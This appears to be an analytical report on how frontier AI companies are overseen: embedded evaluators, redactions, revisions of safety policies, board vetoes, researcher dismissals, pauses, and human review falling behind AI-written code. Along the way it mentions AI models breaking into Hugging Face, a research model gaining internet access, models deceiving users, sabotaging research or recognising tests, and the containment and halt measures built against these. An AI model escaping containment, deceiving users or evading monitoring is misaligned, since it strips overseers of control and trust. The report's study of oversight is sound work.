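A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme's terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than his promise. Apollo set out its arrangement in *A Pilot Towards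 Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions on what Apollo may publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Announced 15 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and safety documents | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems |
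| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Both judgements can be right, because the evaluators have gained a great deal more than a quick test of a finished model would give them, but much less than the pledge led them to expect. Access for six weeks or four months is not permanent, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

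Some evaluators don't meet the forum's condition on independence. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which Mowshowitz thinks is much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners commercially with Anthropic to sell services built on its models. Both firms may do good work, but counting them alongside METR and Transluce would overstate how much independent checking takes place.

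### Findings that stay inside

Evaluators can now see more than they can publish. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

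Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up, a serious concern when the report is about the dangers of rapid progress. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so a reader with the full evidence might prefer a different figure. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

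Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is partly judgement. An accountant who signs off a company's books applies rules that other accountants know, so they can repeat the check. In AI, other researchers need to see the evidence before they can work out what the rules should be.

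OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models may hide more than redactions would. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under each arrangement, the evaluators can still say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

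This makes it possible to count findings withheld from publication. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. But a rising share of withheld findings can be a good sign, because evaluators have confidential material to redact only if they see more than the finished product, such as a company's internal research. An observer should therefore compare the withheld share only between periods with similar access, and should count withheld conclusions separately from withheld evidence. The observer should also record delays separately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is reasonable for a security flaw if the time has a limit.

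### Who decides whether the evaluator comes back

Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, but METR's experience at Anthropic is evidence that they need not be. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

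This is one evaluator at one company, in a year when the company wanted to be seen supporting outside checks. Conditions at OpenAI look less settled, since in October it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute linked to their contact with METR. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to answer its main questions. If this brief report is accurate, OpenAI reduced access within three weeks of the announcement. It would also mean that Apollo's right to speak about its limits works, because the public learned of the change almost at once.

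A useful sign would be whether evaluators get fewer invitations after an unfavourable report than after a favourable one, but collecting enough cases will take years. Legislators could reduce evaluators' dependence on companies sooner by requiring outside checks. The New York State Assembly's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) deals with third-party verification of large AI developers and excludes their affiliates from acting as verifiers. It went to a committee in July. Even under such a law, companies might still choose and pay their verifiers, so an observer would have to check who hires them.

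### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so this total is a poor measure of its AI lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic the year before. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023.

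Campaign money is larger and has grown faster. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light national rules in place of state laws. In 2025 it raised $125 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026 Meta had set aside another $65 million for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

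The two industry efforts together total nearly ten times Anthropic's gift, but the gap between the two sides is smaller because Public First has other donors. These sums date from early in the campaign for the November 2026 elections, and the final totals will be higher. The largest known gift to the critics' side came from an AI company, so the fight is not simply between AI companies and their critics.

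The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) treats the whole safety movement as an interested party. It argues that investors in AI companies also fund the organisations that assess them, and that the people who define the danger then become the official judges of it. The foundation is a partisan opponent of what it calls the censorship industry, and much of its case rests on people's past jobs and political opinions, which are weak evidence about the quality of a test. But its question about funding is fair, and the evaluators' own forum asks members to disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone tracking political money should record the donors behind safety groups as carefully as those behind Leading the Future.

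For campaigns, the natural sign of a tilt is the ratio of the two sides' spending in the same race or on the same bill. Like the adoption rate, it doesn't prove a tilt, since donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. It can also miss the most important effect, which is deterring legislators from proposing laws at all. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians could infer that they risked the same. The super PAC Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. If legislators elsewhere now decide not to propose such laws, there will be no spending against them to measure. A better measure would be the number of AI bills that legislators introduce, weaken or withdraw in each state before and after a super PAC announces that it will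 spend there, compared with the numbers in states where it has made no such announcement.

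## Can anyone at an AI company still say no?

If legislators impose few rules on AI developers, the people best placed to stop a dangerous model are the directors and employees of the company that built it. They can lose that ability even if their posts still exist. The company may replace whoever holds a veto, rewrite the rule that would have triggered it, or leave its staff too worried about their jobs to object.

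### Who holds a veto?

OpenAI's board used its power to say no on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and its directors chose their own colleagues and successors. Nobody had the formal power to overrule them, but the employees could in practice. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to move to Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

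The board's legal powers were the same before and after the crisis, so anyone reading its charter would have noticed no change. The crisis may have revealed a limit that had always existed rather than an erosion of the board's power, since many employees owned a stake in the company and could probably have forced the same result a year earlier. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Their successors asked the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and it concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

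OpenAI has since given its safety overseers more formal power. The board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general listed that power among the conditions for not opposing the restructuring.

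The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. The Foundation's directors elect one another and pick the committee. At the time of the restructuring, Altman and all the other Foundation directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had fixed a problem. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

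Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that special shares would let the trustees elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent, so it matters who will own the company's stock after the public listing Anthropic filed for in October 2026.

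| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can remove them | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The directors | The directors | Dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | None made public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | The trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; stockholders can also change the Trust itself | Has elected directors; no refusal made public |

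Day to day, the Trust has less say than its power over the board suggests. Under Anthropic's rulebook for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether a model goes ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards. They need approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, and the company decides whether it does. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Only the board can change the policy, and it must consult the Trust but doesn't need its agreement.

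### Anthropic's rules, version by version

A written rule can protect a hesitant overseer, because it sets in advance when the company must stop. That protection disappears if the company rewrites the rule before it would have to stop. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and logs the changes, so outsiders can track them.

The table below sorts 34 changes by their effect. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite without an itemised list, so the table includes only its four main changes. "Unclear" covers wording changes and changes that could work either way.

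| Version | Loosened | Dropped | Added or tightened | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

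Twelve changes weakened the policy and twelve strengthened it, though another reader could easily classify a few differently. For example, Anthropic regards version 3.1's new definition of its threshold for automated AI research mainly as a clarification. It counts as weakening here because readers could have taken the old wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which a company would probably reach before it doubled the pace of progress.

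Although the score is even, the kind of commitment changed. Ten of the twelve additions concern reports, reviews and procedures, and the other two created new danger thresholds. But one of the three things Anthropic dropped was the policy's central promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone. The policy now requires Anthropic to explain more but is less likely to make it stop. An observer should therefore count the rules that can delay a model separately from the rest.

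Anthropic's remaining duty to delay applies if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similarly powerful model, or strong evidence that every rival that will have one can contain the risk. Several companies are now close in capability and keep much of their safety work private, so neither condition is likely to hold.

Sometimes a company missed a commitment and then weakened it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The company said it made the change because the short deadline led to rushed tests. That may be right, but an outsider who checked only whether Anthropic met its deadlines would have seen an improvement.

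A company can also keep a rule but fail to apply it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. Version 3.0 introduced these reports, so the new reporting duties have already been useful.

### Did the rules loosen just before they would have applied?

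The clearest case is from May 2025. Anthropic's policy then had AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. On 14 May the company narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it activated level 3 for the first time. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger.

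Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues had believed the standard protected models even from technical staff with authorised access. He thinks that level of protection would have been unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic removed a requirement that it could not have met on schedule.

In the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise before it could have forced a pause, but not at the last minute. The timing looks just as suspicious at first, because on 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. However, crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, not a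 pause, and Anthropic published a report on that risk the same day. The thresholds that could have forced a pause were further off. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years.

On 8 July 2026, version 3.4 changed the threshold for AI research again. Under the new wording, AI that dramatically speeds up research does not cross the threshold if progress slows for other reasons and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the change. METR nonetheless thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration of research below a factor of two, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.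 Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

Coincidence could explain the timing in July. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July, so a day picked at random in that period had a more than 40 percent chance of falling within two weeks after one of them. In the 29 months before version 3.0, with only three revisions, the chance was about 5 percent, so luck is a weaker explanation for May 2025. Even if the timing wasn't luck, a company may discover that a rule is badly written when it first prepares to apply it. A more useful test is whether the old text would have required the company to do something that the new text did not, as appears to be the case for May 2025.

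### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that the old policy was distorting the risk assessments it depended on. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required safeguards strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. He saw no way to build these in time without pausing development, possibly for years, while rivals carried on. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think it made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

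Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would alert the world. Anthropic activated level 3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either, and a company that stopped alone during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals. He credits the old policy with one success of this kind, since the pressure to reach level 3 made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons.

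Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because it is unflattering to his employer. But a company under that pressure could either remove the penalty for an honest answer, as Anthropic did, or keep the penalty and have the Trust or an outside reviewer give the answer. To justify Anthropic's choice, Karnofsky must also rely on his claim that pausing alone would do little good. Critics put more weight on the promise itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts a pledge not to move ahead when that would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Karnofsky replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that it is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

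If his diagnosis is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold, and there is some evidence that it is. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A week earlier it had added a statement to the prospectus that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

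However, little has followed from the admission so far. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications", and it does not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. On a strict reading of the policy, this means that no existing model is "highly capable", and outside review is compulsory only for models with that label. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so an observer who watched only the pages devoted to safety would have missed the most important safety decision of the autumn.

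The public goals that partly replaced the old promise have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an internal method that would match all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways around its weapons filters. The company reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. It had only "moderate confidence" when it set the goal, so the target was probably not trivial, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

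### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a draft in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The main changes were:

- **Dropped:** persuasion, which had been one of four tracked dangers, and which OpenAI now handles through other rules.
- **Loosened:** nuclear and radiological weapons and most kinds of autonomous behaviour moved to a research list without fixed thresholds. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
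- **Added:** a separate category for AI that improves itself, and reports on whether safeguards are sufficient.

These changes do not seem to have let OpenAI release a model that the old rules were about to block. Its models had scored no higher than "medium" for persuasion, below the level that would have prevented a release. They were much closer to the biological threshold, which OpenAI kept. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent as "high" in this category and applied the safeguards the framework required.

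OpenAI will provide a more revealing comparison. Its April 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had the required safeguards ready before it gave that rating, the old rule worked. If it removed the halt requirement first, it repeated the pattern seen at Anthropic in May 2025, with much more at stake.

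### The October dismissals

Boards and review committees depend on employees to tell them about problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

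The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company has secrets that an evaluator doesn't need, and an employee can break a sensible rule for a good reason. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if other employees had shared similar material with a customer or a business partner and kept their jobs. Only the company has the records to check this, but a board committee or a court could ask for them.

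In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Two disputed cases in two and a half years do not establish a pattern, but they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful.

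That caution could weaken oversight even if OpenAI was fully entitled to dismiss all four. A researcher who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR may tell the next evaluator less. One way to detect this would be to compare how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October, and how many of them changed a decision. If employees raised fewer concerns while the number of known incidents stayed the same, that would suggest they were afraid to speak up.

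Some evidence suggests that staff at Anthropic can dissent openly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress tests of alignment methods. In September he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed at the company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic the same month, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". One prominent critic keeping his job is weak evidence of what happens to junior critics. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff from retaliation and gives them a choice of people to whom they can report a breach, anonymously if they wish. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and the company could publish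 the totals without identifying anyone.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

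OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

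Losing eleven days of frontier training is a real setback in a close race, so the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI is able and sometimes willing to stop, but weaker evidence that anyone could stop its leaders. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, the ability to shut a system down, from institutional control, which requires people with the authority and independence to order a shutdown. Altman had publicly backed a slowdown about a week before the second pause began, and most chief executives would want to fix a leak to the internet. A safety committee ordering a pause against the chief executive's wishes shortly before a major launch would be a harder test.

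The new reviews will soon offer better evidence because they produce a decision for every model. OpenAI could publish how many models the reviewers sent back and why. If every model passes on the first attempt, planting a fault would help show whether the reviewers are alert.

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to say publicly who inside can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They accept an answer only if it contains four things:

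- a named person with the authority to take the decision, who can later explain it;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

These requirements make it harder for companies to answer questions about safety by describing a process, as they often do. The authors prefer a company's frank admission that it has never used a stop to an account of its procedures.

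They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops can mean that reviewers are alert, but they can also mean that the company is careless and dangerous plans keep reaching the last check. Suppose reviewers at one company challenge 40 decisions in a year, 12 of them change, and no release needs stopping. Reviewers at another company also challenge 40 decisions, but managers change none of them, and the reviewers have to block two releases at the last moment. The second company would score higher on a count of stops, although objections had far more influence at the first.

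A reviewer who could never stop a decision would probably get fewer decisions changed. In the paper's example, bank supervisors send a thousand questions and warnings for each time they use their strongest powers, and banks respond because they know an order could follow.

A company could satisfy the test on paper. It could record a challenge after taking the decision, when the objection had no chance of success. It could set the trigger for a stop so high that no model would ever reach it, or test the stop on a model that nobody needed. It could rename an evaluator a supervisor but keep the right to end the evaluator's contract. The number of changed decisions is especially easy to inflate, because a reviewer can ask for new wording in 12 documents and report 12 changes. An observer should therefore count a change only if it affected what the company built, released or delayed.

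By that standard, some apparent successes count for less. After criticising Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version. That would be a real response to a challenge, but it would not be a changed decision if the revision only gave a better argument for the same one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. However, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of that report for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto their review and did not use it.

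The test is still only a proposal. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and the authors present their fifty historical examples as illustrations, not as proof that the same methods work for AI. The four requirements are still useful because they give outsiders facts to look for in place of a vague claim of control.

OpenAI's pauses are dated examples of the company using a stop. A complete answer would also include who ordered each pause and how many decisions changed after a challenge. Anthropic's policy identifies the two officers who decide and the date the current rules took effect, but it doesn't require the company to test a stop or to publish how often the officers changed their minds. The August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. A company can shelve a model because it costs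 too much to run, so Model 2 would count as a stop only if the record showed that a safety objection came before the decision and that Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

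## Can reviewers keep up with what they review?

A person with the authority to stop an AI model also has to notice when there is a reason to stop it. Reviewers can lose that ability even if nobody has replaced them, threatened them or changed their rules. The work may grow faster than they can read it, or become too complicated for them to judge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives an example from before AI. In a technical dispute about emissions, the US Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The court could still have overruled the agency, but his support for it didn't show that he had checked its reasoning. This problem differs from policy drift because the rule may still fit the world while the people who apply it fall behind.

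### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to measure this problem in companies that use AI to do AI research. On their definition, people oversee the research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The *oversight gap* is then a difference:

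oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose 40 reviewers each spend five hours a day checking changes to a company's code. There are 400 changes a day, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. The checks take 200 hours, which is all the time the reviewers have, so there is no gap. If AI tools raise the number of changes to 3,200 a day, proper checks would take 1,600 hours. The gap is then 1,400 hours a day, and reviewers have less than four minutes on average for each change.

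In practice, nobody knows how long a proper check takes, and people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether the need for oversight is rising or falling, rather than trying to estimate how much is needed. They also distinguish achieved oversight from the *capacity* for it, because a company may have enough skilled reviewers and still skip reviews to save time. AI can add to capacity, since agents leave detailed logs of their work and can free up researchers' time for checking.

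The paper proposes 14 metrics. Four measure only automation or the pace of progress: scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency, how a company divides its computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The other ten are relevant to oversight.

| Metric | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI alone, people alone and both together | Need | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
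| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Need | Models may recognise the test |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Need | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Need | Practice may differ from the list |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Need and achieved oversight | Staff may understate it |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Need and achieved oversight | Nobody counts defects that nobody finds |
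| Researchers' time spent on checking | Achieved oversight | Time is a poor measure of attention |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity and achieved oversight | Hiring changes for many reasons |
| Staff surveys on AI use | Capacity | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Share of planted sabotage that reviewers catch | Capacity | A test environment differs from real work |

The surveys take little effort, but METR concluded that Anthropic's survey of its staff gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. The defect count is much more informative, but it is the most laborious oversight metric to collect. It can also mislead, because companies give their riskiest changes the most review, so heavily reviewed code may contain more defects than code nobody read. A company could avoid this problem by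 choosing some ordinary changes at random for extra review and comparing them with the rest.

### How much do people still check?

Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's new code in February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and said that its engineers approve the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

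It is harder to find out how much of this work anyone reads. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. He says that several AI reviewers check each change and that Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". People also check a sample of the AI reviewers' approvals, weighted toward risky changes. Clinton doesn't give the share of changes that a person reads, but Anthropic logs every automated approval, so it could calculate and publish that share.

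The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, told the software developer Simon Willison that it still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

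Other companies work in similar ways. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14 percent said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers are struggling.

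People keep a larger part in decisions than in writing code. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Over six months, people there also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is evidence that researchers still follow what the agents do, although many of these interventions may have helped a stuck agent rather than corrected a hidden mistake.

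### When review becomes routine approval

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later measured the effect in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through a coding session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

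Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to welcome a low figure. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent is good evidence of fatigue only if Anthropic chose the moment of the test at random.

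Real users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones.

Similar failures occur in aviation. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion essay, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55 percent of the time when an automated system misled them, although they had the information to catch the mistake. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who lack competence from those who have bad incentives. Anthropic's testers were professionals facing an obvious danger, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of their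 approvals, and training alone would probably not have helped them much.

### Who chooses what an official sees?

Even an attentive reviewer can fail if someone else selects the evidence. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that officials can keep the formal right to decide while the real capacity to govern moves to whoever controls the information they receive. One example is China's Tang dynasty, whose emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages because the civil service was too slow. The messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and their office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor's.

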